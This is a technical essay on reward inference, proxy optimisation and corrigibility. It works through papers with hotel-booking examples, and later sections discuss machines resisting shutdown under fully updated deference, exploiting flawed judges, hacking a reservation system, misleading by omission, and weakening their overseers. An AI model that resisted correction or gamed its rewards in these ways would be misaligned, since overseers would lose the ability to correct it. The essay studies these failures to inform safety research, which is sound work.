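A choice is evidence of what someone wants only relative to her other options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies machines that are wrong about those options. In one example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she considered both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

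The hotel assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose a traveller cares mostly about location, but the Central is full, so she books the Ring Road. Her booking is no evidence about θ because she had no choice. If the assistant thinks the Central had rooms, it takes the booking as strong evidence that she is price-minded, as it did in the first worked example. After three such trips, with β at 1, it puts the odds that she is price-minded at about 8,000 to 1.

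Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids with lava on them. They varied which routes each person could choose from and which routes the robot thought were available. They compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the person's real options. Regret, their measure of how much worse the first robot did, can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to bring the robot's inferred reward closer to the true one.

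| The robot's assumed options | Her best route is among | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Both sets | 0.04 |
| All her real options and some extra | Both sets | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and some extra | Both sets | −0.001 |
| All her real options and some extra | The assumed options only | 0.23 |
| Some of her real options and some extra | The assumed options only | 2.06 |

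Median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors did not change what the robot did. The average regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues proved that regret therefore averages zero when the two arrangements are equally likely.

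The bottom row contains the worst cases, with regret of up to 24.7. Here the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person who dislikes lava has to choose between a route with eight squares of it and one with nine, and takes the one with eight. The robot thinks her options were routes with eight, two or no squares of lava. It considers only two hypotheses, that each square is worth −1 to her or +1, and assumes a β of 1. If the value were −1, she would almost never choose eight squares from those options, and if it were +1, she would choose them 99.7% of the time. Her choice therefore shifts the odds by more than 3,000 to 1 towards +1, meaning that she likes lava. With the correct set of options, it would have shifted them by 2.7 to 1 towards −1.

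Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. If the assumed set includes all the person's real options, it usually contains something worse than what she chose, so the robot is less likely to update directly away from the truth. This limits the damage but does not prevent it, since the assistant that overlooked the full hotel and the robot in the peanut example had both assumed too many options.

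Only one kind of error is easy to detect. If the person does something missing from the robot's list of options, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their sets of options at random, so the averages do not measure how common each error is among real people. They also tested a more realistic bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, and measured a regret of 0.67.

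### Biases that the machine knows about

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan separated the effect of a person's biases on reward inference from the effect of modeling those biases incorrectly. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They represented each bias as a change to a perfect planner's calculation, such as overestimating the chance of good outcomes, looking only a few steps ahead or counting losses more heavily than gains.

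The optimist near the hole, described earlier, was easier to read than a rational person once the machine knew her bias. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, the same was true of every type of bias except the one based on gains and losses, at some strength and given enough data. A driving simulation gives another example. A driver had to merge into traffic, and the machine had to work out which of four reward functions she had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the machine did hardly better than guessing. On average, it gave the true function a probability of about 25%. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed made her overtake by leaving the road, and the average rose to about 50%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the scores in the paper.)

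When the machine wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it did much worse. In some cases it would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep its prior. The damage from the wrong model was far larger than the differences between biases.

However, the machine did not need an exact model. In many cases, a machine given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Modelling a person as short-sighted also helped when the model had the wrong form of short-sightedness. These results fit those of Hong and colleagues better than the worst cases of Skalse and Abate, and they come from similarly small problems. Chan and colleagues used only 64 possible reward functions in the random problems, each with three unknown numbers, so they could not include a function like the one that gives 899 for booking and −1,000 for staying.

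### Training from comparisons

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and says which is better. They train a reward model to give each answer a score r that explains these judgements, and then train the language model to score well. The usual assumption about the person is again noisy rationality:

P(she prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/β))

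Comparisons avoid one of the problems above. Freedman and colleagues point out that the person's options in a comparison are the two things she is comparing, so the machine knows those options. As before, a wrong β is harmless if it is the same for every comparison. But the formula still assumes that only r pushes her choices in one direction.

If 70% of raters prefer a confident answer containing a mistake they don't know about to a careful answer without one, the fitted score of the confident answer is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, when β is 1. Adding more raters makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error. Steinhardt and Evans warned about this kind of error, since a machine that overestimates what a person knows will misread what she wants.

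The formula can also fail when every rater judges correctly. Suppose nine travellers in ten are 1 point better off with plan A than with plan B, and the tenth is 100 points worse off. If each traveller picks the plan that is better for her, A wins 90% of comparisons and scores 2.2 points higher than B, even though the average traveller is 9.1 points worse off with A. The formula treats the tenth traveller's choice as random noise in a single person's judgement, so it ignores the size of her loss.

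Differences in how hard things are to judge cause another error. Suppose A is the best of three plans, but its advantages are hard to see, so raters prefer it to B and to C only 51% of the time. B is obviously better than C, so they prefer it 99% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the scores that fit best put B about 0.7 points above A, because B wins many more comparisons. The fitted formula then predicts that raters prefer B to A about 67% of the time, but they actually do so only 49% of the time.

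The noisily rational model tolerated more error in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper, where it was enough for the human to choose the best action most often. There, the machine could find a reward function to match any set of choice probabilities that gave every action some chance. With pairwise comparisons, three percentages generally do not match any three scores, so the machine has to compromise, and the compromise favours the plan that is easy to judge. A machine with information about how hard A was to judge could allow for more noise in the comparisons involving A, and would then treat 51% as a sign of a real advantage. That information would have to come from outside the comparisons, because the percentages alone are equally consistent with A being hardly better than the others.

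## What strong optimisation does with a reward that leaves something out

Hong and colleagues conceded that their bound on the error in θ doesn't limit the harm a machine can do by acting on a wrong reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied rewards that leave out something a person values. They proved that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps increasing such a reward eventually makes the person worse off than she was at the start, and that the loss has no limit.

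### A fixed budget and a missing attribute

In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, which are numbers that measure things the person values. Her utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C limits which states are possible, and it also rises with every attribute, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. The robot gets a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes. The only assumptions about how the robot works are that it changes the world gradually and that the proxy score approaches its highest possible value.

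Suppose the hotel assistant now also books the traveller's meals and has €160 a day for both. Each doubling of spending on either the room or meals is worth 1 point to her, so her utility is log₂(room/10) + log₂(meals/10). The designers told the assistant only about the room term.

| Room | Meals | Assistant's score | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €120 | 2.00 | 5.58 |
| €80 | €80 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
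| €120 | €40 | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| €150 | €10 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| €157.50 | €2.50 | 3.98 | 1.98 |
| €159.84 | €0.16 | 4.00 | −1.97 |

At first the assistant helps her, because she was spending too little on the room. After €80, each extra euro improves the room less and hurts her meals more. The last €9.84 raises the assistant's score by only 0.09 points and lowers hers by almost 6.

Theorem 2 gives the general conditions. A state is acceptable at level u if it is possible and worth at least u to her. The theorem requires the set of acceptable states to be *compact* for every u, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state remains acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this requirement is equivalent to a guarantee that, for any u, optimising the proxy eventually brings her utility down to u or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The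 guarantee applies to any omitted attribute and any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it covers.

The proof works for any optimisation method. In the example with u = 3.91, the acceptable state with the best room has €150 for the room and €10 for meals. Moving one more euro to the room gives a higher score, so the highest scores all lie outside the acceptable set, and a machine that gets close enough to the maximum has to leave that set. The same argument works for any u.

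The example meets the requirement because neither kind of spending can exceed €160 and her utility falls without limit as either approaches zero. (The paper's attributes can take any real value, so the attributes here are actually the logarithms of the amounts.) If she valued a euro equally whether it went to meals or the room, the requirement would fail, and moving money to the room would never hurt her. The guarantee also requires that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If her employer insisted on at least €40 a day for meals, the assistant could not push her utility below its starting value of 5.58.

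The NeurIPS (2020) review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* summarises the theorem as roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. Whether one exists depends on what the designers left out. The paper's example is a recommender system in which advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being count equally towards total utility, and the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Optimising any two of them raises total utility at first and then lowers it. Negative values also use up the limit of 100, so optimisation doesn't push the omitted attributes below zero. The total ends at about 14.1 out of a possible 20, so the loss is limited. The NeurIPS meta-review expresses doubt about how far the paper's results apply to current systems.

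### Two remedies and what they ask of the person

The first remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain for her, provided the proxy matches her true utility when the omitted attributes stay at their present values. She doesn't have to list everything she cares about, but the robot has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a difficult problem. The rule can also block improvements. In the example, the assistant isn't allowed to change the €120 for meals, so the room stays at €40.

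The second remedy is to let the person intervene at regular intervals. She sees what the robot has done so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before she can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to improve the ones in the proxy.

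She should then give the robot the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the utility she gains from putting a little more of the limited resource into each. At the start of the example, another euro adds 0.036 points if spent on the room and 0.012 if spent on meals, so she asks for a better room. By Theorem 3, an efficient robot given the most sensitive attributes raises her utility as long as it stays close enough to the starting state. She can repeat the process until the sensitivities are equal, which happens here at €80 each.

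The assistant must not act faster than she can check and correct it. If it moves €10 between her checks, she can stop it when spending on the room reaches €80. If it moves €100, she finds €140 spent on the room and €20 on meals, a split worth 4.81 to her, which is less than the one she started with.

This remedy requires her to see the whole state, know which attributes matter most to her at that moment, including ones the proxy omits, and choose the new proxy correctly. If she looked only at photographs of the room, she would never tell the assistant to stop. The robot must also leave her able to change its proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the off-switch game on this point. They leave uncertainty about preferences and limits on human rationality to future work, so their human resembles the error-free person in Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper.

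If the robot can hold omitted attributes constant and the human also updates the proxy, the process reaches the best possible state. At each update, she names her most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one off against the other. The proof assumes diminishing returns (U is concave) and rising costs (C is convex).

### When an accurate reward still produces a bad policy

A learned reward can cover everything and still be wrong about cases that were rare in its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They proved that a sufficiently small error on the data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed size of error, some realistic data distributions allow a very bad policy. They found similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point,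 as language model developers commonly do.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a hypothetical language model that recommends a real hotel 99% of the time and an invented one 1% of the time. A real hotel is worth 0 and an invented one −1. An automated judge scores real hotels correctly but gives invented ones +1. On the model's ordinary answers the judge looks good, since it is exactly right 99% of the time and its mean squared error is only 0.04. Training against the judge multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × score) and rescales, where λ is the optimisation pressure.

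| Optimisation pressure λ | Share of invented hotels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

Dandapanthula and colleagues proved a bound for any reward used in this kind of training:

regret ≤ (λ/2) × coverage factor × reward error

Regret here compares the model with one trained on the true reward, after charging both for moving away from the original. The reward error is the variance of the gap between true and learned reward over the answers that experts have labelled. The *coverage factor* is the largest ratio between how often an optimised model gives an answer and how often that answer turns up among the labelled ones. (It takes the worst case over models trained on any blend of the true and learned rewards.)

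If the experts label ordinary answers, the reward error in the example is 0.04 however strong the optimisation. At λ = 1, the coverage factor is 2.7, the bound is 0.05 and the actual regret is 0.03. At λ = 10, the factor is about 100, the bound is about 20 and the actual regret is 1.45. The bound becomes loose, but it shows that a small error on the data is reassuring only if the data contain enough of what the machine will do after optimisation.

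Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore propose labelling the answers an optimised model is likely to give, which they call *envelope sampling*. Suppose there are 1,000 different invented hotels and each label corrects the judge only on the labelled answer. Just under 20,000 labels collected this way are enough to correct the judge on all 1,000 with 95% confidence. With 186,000 labels on ordinary answers, a model trained at λ = 10 would still, with 95% probability, recommend invented hotels more than 70% of the time. In experiments on clinical notes and flattery, envelope sampling also reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, while labelling ordinary answers did not.

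The method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues say designers typically can't verify this. The method also treats the experts' labels as true, so it can't correct mistakes the experts share.

Some errors are harmless however hard the machine optimises. If raters score every hotel in Lyon 2 points too high because they like Lyon, the ranking of hotels within Lyon stays the same. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that learning from differences between answers to the same question removes this kind of bias, whereas learning from the raw scores may not. When rewards are linear in the features, the differences can be noisier, so neither method is always better. Their regret bounds also rely on coverage. A bias towards particular answers, like the judge's, doesn't cancel out in the differences.

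A small error can also accumulate over time. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose a stay is worth 10 to the traveller, and the designers also give the assistant 0.5 for each day she holds a booking. After each stay, she must wait thirty days to book again. If she always travels the day after booking, the assistant averages about 0.33 a day. If it keeps postponing the trip, it gets 0.5 a day and she never travels.

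### More capable machines

In the recommendation example, the damage grew with optimisation pressure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when a very capable agent maximises any fixed reward for outcomes. They compare two robots that know nothing about the designer's wishes. One runs a random, untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function, so it rearranges the world to increase that reward, which is probably a disaster. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two outcomes.

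To stay above that threshold, the designer has to convey at least D/a bits of information about the true reward. The term a is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Most of the safe outcomes the designer identifies will turn out to be unattainable, so she has to identify many of them. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

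Those figures are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the threshold is 0.5, maximising an unrelated reward is worth about 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second theorem allows the designer to group outcomes of equal value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help very little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together.

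They also prove that limited optimisation can help. However few bits the designer conveys, some proxy, optimised to some positive level, does better than the uninformed policy, provided the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true utility. The table of rooms and meals shows the same pattern, with her utility highest at €80 each. But the theorem does not give the level of optimisation at which the designer should stop.

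### When keeping uncertainty helps

Russell's proposal suggests the reply that a machine uncertain about the reward would not push one attribute to the extreme. Suppose the assistant assigns probability p to the traveller caring about meals as much as about the room, and probability 1 − p to her not caring about meals at all. If it can't ask her, it maximises the probability-weighted average of the two utility functions, and so spends a share p/(1 + p) of the budget on meals.

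| Probability that meals matter | Spending on meals | Her utility if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €53.33 | 5.83 |
| 10% | €14.55 | 4.40 |
| 1% | €1.58 | 1.33 |
| 0 | As little as possible | No lower limit |

The uncertain assistant optimises just as hard as before, but its target now includes meals, weighted by how likely they are to matter. If that probability is 50%, she does better than at the start, and if it is 1%, she does much worse. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues also applies to a machine that never resolves its uncertainty. Their proof begins with a proxy equal to the average true reward given everything the designer has conveyed, which is exactly what such a machine would maximise.

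When the assistant can ask her, it expects to gain 0.38 points by asking if p is 50%, but only 0.06 if p is 1%. At 1%, it therefore asks only if the question barely inconveniences her. Marklund and colleagues also recommend that agents keep learning the reward and ask about outcomes they are unsure of, but they leave open when this prevents a catastrophe.

Anca Dragan, by then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, discussed the limits of this reply in a talk. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes several ways in which a reward learned from people goes wrong:

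- People approve of things they would reject if they knew more. For example, an assistant hacks a full restaurant's system and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user is pleased to have a table.
- Something harmful never appears in training but lies on the best path to the goal later.
- Something is good in small amounts and bad in large ones, such as persuasion, and training shows only small amounts.

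She considers the danger serious once a machine can pursue its goal coherently in new situations. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it couldn't predict that people would mind. Language models can now predict this, but developers train them on rewards learned from feedback and have no reliable way to make those predictions the target instead. When she asked a model a moral question, it answered no if she requested an explanation and yes if she asked for only a yes or no.

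Dragan said that keeping a full distribution over reward functions, instead of a single estimate, helps with accidental correlations but not with systematically biased feedback. For example, if all the traveller's past trips with expensive rooms also had expensive meals, her ratings can't show which she liked. An assistant that keeps both possibilities open will hedge or ask her, while one that concludes she liked only the rooms will cut spending on meals.

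Now suppose she compares trips at check-in, when she has seen the room but hasn't eaten. The assistant offers her €120 for the room and €40 for meals, or €80 for each, and treats her answers as judgements of the whole trip. With a noise level β of 1, she picks the first option about 64% of the time because she is judging only the room. She would pick it about 40% of the time if she were judging both. After 100 comparisons split 64 to 36, an assistant that started at even odds calculates odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that meals don't matter to her. It then spends less than a cent a day on them and expects to gain almost nothing by asking.

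## Whether deference lasts once the machine has learned enough

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because the person knows something about U that it doesn't. But the machine also learns from her, so over time it has less reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the four researchers who introduced the term "corrigible", calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. If a machine defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn from people. If it has the wrong goal by then, it will resist correction just as a machine with a fixed objective would.

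### The formula as uncertainty shrinks

In Theorem 2, the incentive to defer is Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction), and the machine defers exactly when β < σ²/(2|μ|). As σ approaches zero, the first term disappears and the second approaches |μ| / (1 + exp(|μ|/β)), which is the expected loss from the person's mistakes about an action whose value the machine knows. Δ therefore becomes negative for anyone who ever makes mistakes.

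Suppose the hotel assistant starts with σ = 2 for a certain kind of booking, and each of the traveller's past choices gives it a reading of U with a standard error of 4. By the usual rule for combining normal estimates, σ² after n readings is 16/(4 + n). If the estimate μ stays at 1, the limit on β falls as follows:

| Readings | σ | The assistant asks only if β is below | How often a person with that β would reject a booking worth 1 |
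|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 38% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 36 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 156 | 0.32 | 0.05 | About 2 in a billion |

After 36 readings, the assistant stops asking a traveller with a β of 0.2, who wrongly rejects such a booking about once in 150 times. Even with unlimited readings, asking her would lose less than 0.01 points on average, but a machine that maximises expected value stops asking whenever Δ is negative, however small the loss. With a person who never errs, Δ stays positive but shrinks from 0.004 at σ = 0.5 to about 0.000002 at σ = 0.25, where almost any drawback to asking outweighs it.

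Even a machine that knows exactly what the traveller likes gains by asking her as long as she may know facts that it doesn't, such as a flood at the hotel. As in the partially observable game, this reason for asking also disappears once she has no useful information that the machine lacks.

### Resisting shutdown in order to learn

A machine can also foresee that it will learn more, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, gives the example of a machine that considers three theories of what people want equally likely: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips. When its programmer reaches for the off switch, it concludes that blue was wrong.

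If the machine now picks one of the other two theories, or makes half of each product, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want, which partly overlaps with the machine's goal. If it rates that outcome at 60%, it prefers shutdown to guessing. With 1,000 theories left instead of two, guessing would be worth about 0.1%, so even a slight overlap would make shutdown better than guessing. But the machine can also stay on, ask people which product and colour they like, and then make it, which is worth nearly 100%.

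Russell replies that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action that the machine can propose in the off-switch game. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it might cause harm, because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, then the machine can't be sure that people will allow it and should ask. This works if the machine has some hypothesis under which people would be right to stop it, but the paperclip machine has none. Staying on beats shutdown under both of its remaining theories, so its incentive to defer is zero at best.

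Yudkowsky adds that a machine can stop learning and act before it is certain. It stops when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain from having it.

### Certainty about the wrong goal

The σ in the table above depends on the number of readings, not on whether they are right. Suppose the hotel is actually worth −2 to the traveller, but "last room" banners have hurried her into past bookings, so each reading is 3 points too high on average. After 156 readings, the assistant estimates the hotel's value at 1 with a σ of 0.32, exactly as it would for someone who likes the hotel. If it believes her β is 0.2, it books it without asking.

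The assistant calculates that she would object about 2% of the time, nearly always by mistake. If she does object, its estimate falls from 1 to about 0.6, so it still books. The assistant's prior allowed for a value of −2. The error was in its human model, which left out the effect of banners, and every further reading of the same kind made it more confident.

Yudkowsky distinguishes between two kinds of safe machine. An aligned *sovereign* has goals so good that nobody needs to stop it, while a corrigible machine lets people stop and change it if its goals are wrong. He accepts that a perfect rule for learning what people want would produce an aligned sovereign, and that such a rule is almost certainly simpler than a full statement of human preferences. But if the rule contains a mistake, the finished machine won't let anyone correct that mistake. He expects every rule that people can state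 today to lead to a goal far from human values. No theorem establishes this judgement, but his point about correction doesn't depend on the size of the error.

### Replies to the objection

Russell's main reply is that a machine that has learned what people want doesn't need switching off. To be certain of a very bad goal, he says, it would need a prior that gave every other goal zero probability. This argument holds only if the machine's model of humans is also correct. In the banner example, a machine becomes nearly certain of something false although its prior included the truth.

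Russell also considers a prior that excludes the true goal but includes another that would give people at least 99.9% as much value. People would probably still be far better off than without the machine. This reply doesn't require a perfect human model, but it assumes that the error in the outcome is small, which a small error in the model or the reward doesn't guarantee. A more modest version is that researchers might improve human models as fast as machines become more capable, so that the models are always good enough for the machines that exist at the time.

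Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, argues that fully updated deference is a weak objection to the approach itself. He points out that in Yudkowsky's standard example, the machine gives the true goal zero probability, a mistake any supporter of the approach would want to avoid. If the machine does consider the true goal possible, it resists shutdown because it believes people will be better off if it stays on. Shutdown would harm them if that belief is right, and Vendrov expects more capable machines to be wrong less often.

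Vendrov's argument separates two problems that Yudkowsky's example combines, but it also depends on a correct human model. A more capable machine predicts better, but several wrong accounts of a person's goals can predict her behaviour perfectly. Vendrov concedes that getting the prior right is hard. He also worries that well-calibrated uncertainty may make machines less competitive, leading developers to choose machines that act effectively over those with accurate beliefs.

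Rohin Shah, who led the work on learning people's biases, isn't troubled by a machine that refuses to switch off. He says that if a toddler in a rage wished its parents were dead, parents who wanted only the best for the toddler would not grant the wish. He also expects a well-designed machine to learn for a very long time before it acts on its own. A machine with billions of years to use what it learned would do well to spend 1,000 years settling one question about people's goals if that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the eventual value.

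Shah himself says that the machine's set of goals and its model of how behaviour relates to them must be exactly right, and that nobody knows how to ensure this. He thinks the approach may therefore have narrow safety margins, though he doubts that a slight error would produce a machine willing to kill people, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to die. The toddler comparison has the same weakness. The parents are right about what is good for the child, but a machine with a wrong model of humans would also regard a person's protests as a tantrum.

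In a newer reply, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a shutdown request is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so a machine that cares about people will often want to comply. Suppose a machine believes that carrying on has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe worth −100,000 and otherwise gains 20. Its expected gain is about 10, so it carries on. If people are 1,000 times as likely to make an urgent shutdown request when a catastrophe is coming, a request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 9%, and the machine shuts down.

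If the machine initially assigns a probability of one in ten billion to being badly wrong, however, the same request raises it only to one in ten million, and the machine carries on. Thorstad's argument therefore requires the machine to keep a large enough probability that it is badly wrong and to treat the request as evidence of this, but it doesn't require a perfect model of humans. Thorstad thinks sceptics have yet to show that machines would be confused or indifferent enough to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

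Clark (2026) argues in the preprint *The Veto Variable* that even a correct goal may not be enough to make deference last. A machine that cares about human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it can still gain by making people less likely to override it. If 1,000 people out of eight billion hold that power and the machine adds everyone's welfare together equally, even ruining those 1,000 lives would reduce the total by only about one part in eight million. The argument assumes that the harm is limited to the overseers and that the machine sees no value in being corrected. If the machine expects correction to help, because it doubts its goal or its competence, it has a reason to keep its overseers independent, however few they are. Russell could also answer that a correct model of people would include their wish to stay in charge.

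### Whether uncertainty only renames the problem

Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, objects more generally that choosing a learning rule that ends at a good goal is the old problem of specifying a good goal in another form, and that the uncertainty along the way is a distraction. In *alignment research exercises*, he asks students to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the alignment problem. One reader couldn't see how the suggested answer showed that such a machine would be dangerous, and proposed a different weakness, that what the machine can learn depends on how well the overseer can teach it.

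Russell answers the charge of renaming with an analogy. Nobody can work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, but a programmer can write an algorithm that does it and prove the algorithm correct. By the critics' reasoning, he says, computer science has never made any progress. Replacing an answer with a procedure can make a problem much easier, as the analogy shows. But the proof of correctness relies on an exact definition of a square root, and anyone can check the result by multiplying it by itself. There is no comparable test for a person's goals because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, a person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

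Shah raises a practical difficulty for systems trained with deep learning. To be safe in this way, the trained network itself would have to remain uncertain about what people want, but training constrains only its behavior on the training inputs. Many different networks would behave identically on those inputs, and only some would reason with this uncertainty. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

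### Making deference a separate aim

The alternative is to give the machine a reason to defer that doesn't depend on its uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) does this by rewarding deference directly. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies how an AI agent and its overseer can learn to cooperate, describes Nayebi's framework as a way to meet the criteria for corrigibility without uncertainty about preferences.

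Nayebi first proves that a machine with one stream of rewards can't meet all the criteria in every environment. The proof adds three things to an ordinary decision process:

- a shutdown action that pays 0 forever
- a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward
- catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive.

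Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, the constant replacement reward is 2.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Ordinary work is worth at most 10 in total and tampering is worth 21, so the machine tampers. It also resists shutdown whenever carrying on is worth more than 0, and it will go through a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows. The proof assumes that the machine values the replacement rewards as much as genuine ones. A machine that judged the future by its present goals would have no reason to tamper.

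Nayebi then replaces the single reward with five separate ones, called *heads*, ranked by importance:

| Head | How the machine scores |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| 2. Access to the switch | 0 if its move leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, and less than 0 otherwise |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 if not |
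| 4. Caution | 0 if its move leaves a list of other goals as achievable as before, falling to −1 |
| 5. Task | The ordinary reward, between −B and B |

The machine multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so it still maximises a single number. The size of the gaps between the weights protects deference. Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 300, 200, 150, 100 and 1. If the machine acts without approval, it loses 600 points on the first head. Even if acting let it do as well as possible on the remaining heads, and waiting meant doing as badly as possible, it could regain at most 402 points, so waiting would still score 198 points higher.

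Nayebi proves that with such gaps, the machine always waits for approval, never interferes with the switch and never lies in a one-round game. The proof covers the partially observable off-switch game, with messages added, and it doesn't require the person to be rational. The machine also doesn't need to be uncertain, so it still waits after it has learned everything about her. (The game's only moves are to act, wait or switch off. It has no tampering action of the kind used in the proof against single rewards.)

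The machine's deference may not benefit the person. Nayebi gives the example of someone who approves everything, when an approved action is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1. The machine meets every one-round criterion for corrigibility, yet she loses 2. To prove that she benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that she is *vigilant*, meaning that she switches the machine off whenever the information she has makes the action look worse than shutdown. The machine can defer without a correct model of the human, but its deference helps her only if she decides well.

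### When the machine learns the heads imperfectly

In practice, a machine would have to learn the heads from data. Nayebi's abstract describes heads learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorems require the error in the weighted total to stay below a limit in every possible history. A small average error doesn't ensure this, as the automated judge that misjudged every invented hotel showed.

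For one round, the chance that the machine acts without approval, lies or takes an incautious step is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where Nayebi's Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are safety margins, unrelated to the incentive to defer. They are the least that the machine gains by waiting instead of acting, by telling the truth instead of lying, and by being cautious. With the weights above, and 0.1 as the smallest possible penalty for incaution, the margins are 198, 198 and 8.

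Suppose the machine plans perfectly and each head is wrong by at most 0.0001. If all five errors are in the same direction, the weighted total is wrong by up to about 0.075, and the bound on failure is about 4%. With errors of 0.01 per head, the bound is over 400%, so it guarantees nothing. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the errors in the weighted total grow by the same factor. The real failure rate could be much lower, since the bound assumes the worst case.

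The result for many rounds is weaker still. The machine might break a rule now to earn more later, so each margin has to exceed everything it could gain in later rounds. Nayebi finds that this is possible without further changes only if γ is below 1/3, even when the smallest penalty for incaution is 1. In fact, γ must be below 1/9. The margin for caution is always less than the fourth weight, while the possible later gains include all four safety weights, each at least as large as the fourth, so they total more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times the fourth weight. With γ below 1/9, a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one, which rules out most planning. For larger γ, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards but doesn't work out the proof.

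The bound on failure also grows with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply it by about 1.1 billion. The guarantee that the person benefits over many rounds is informative only if every safe outcome is worth the maximum, B, and the machine makes no errors. A machine that makes no errors and has large enough margins has zero chance of failure, however many rounds it plays.

### What designers must still get right

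Nayebi describes what remains as ordinary machine-learning work on data, testing and the choice of weights. That work includes defining each head correctly, and the definitions leave gaps:

- **The off switch.** The second head penalises any change in the chance that the switch works. A machine that repaired a broken switch would lose points, although Soares and colleagues wanted machines to repair them.
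- **Truthfulness.** A true statement can mislead by leaving something out. Once the first four heads are satisfied, the machine picks whichever permitted message earns the most task reward, given how the person will respond. If the task reward favours bookings, the assistant can tell a traveller in a wheelchair that a hotel is five minutes from the conference and not mention the steps.
- **Side effects.** The fourth head protects only the goals on the designers' list and others that happen to be affected in the same way.
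- **Successors.** Any system the machine creates must inherit the same heads, which Nayebi builds into the action that creates one.

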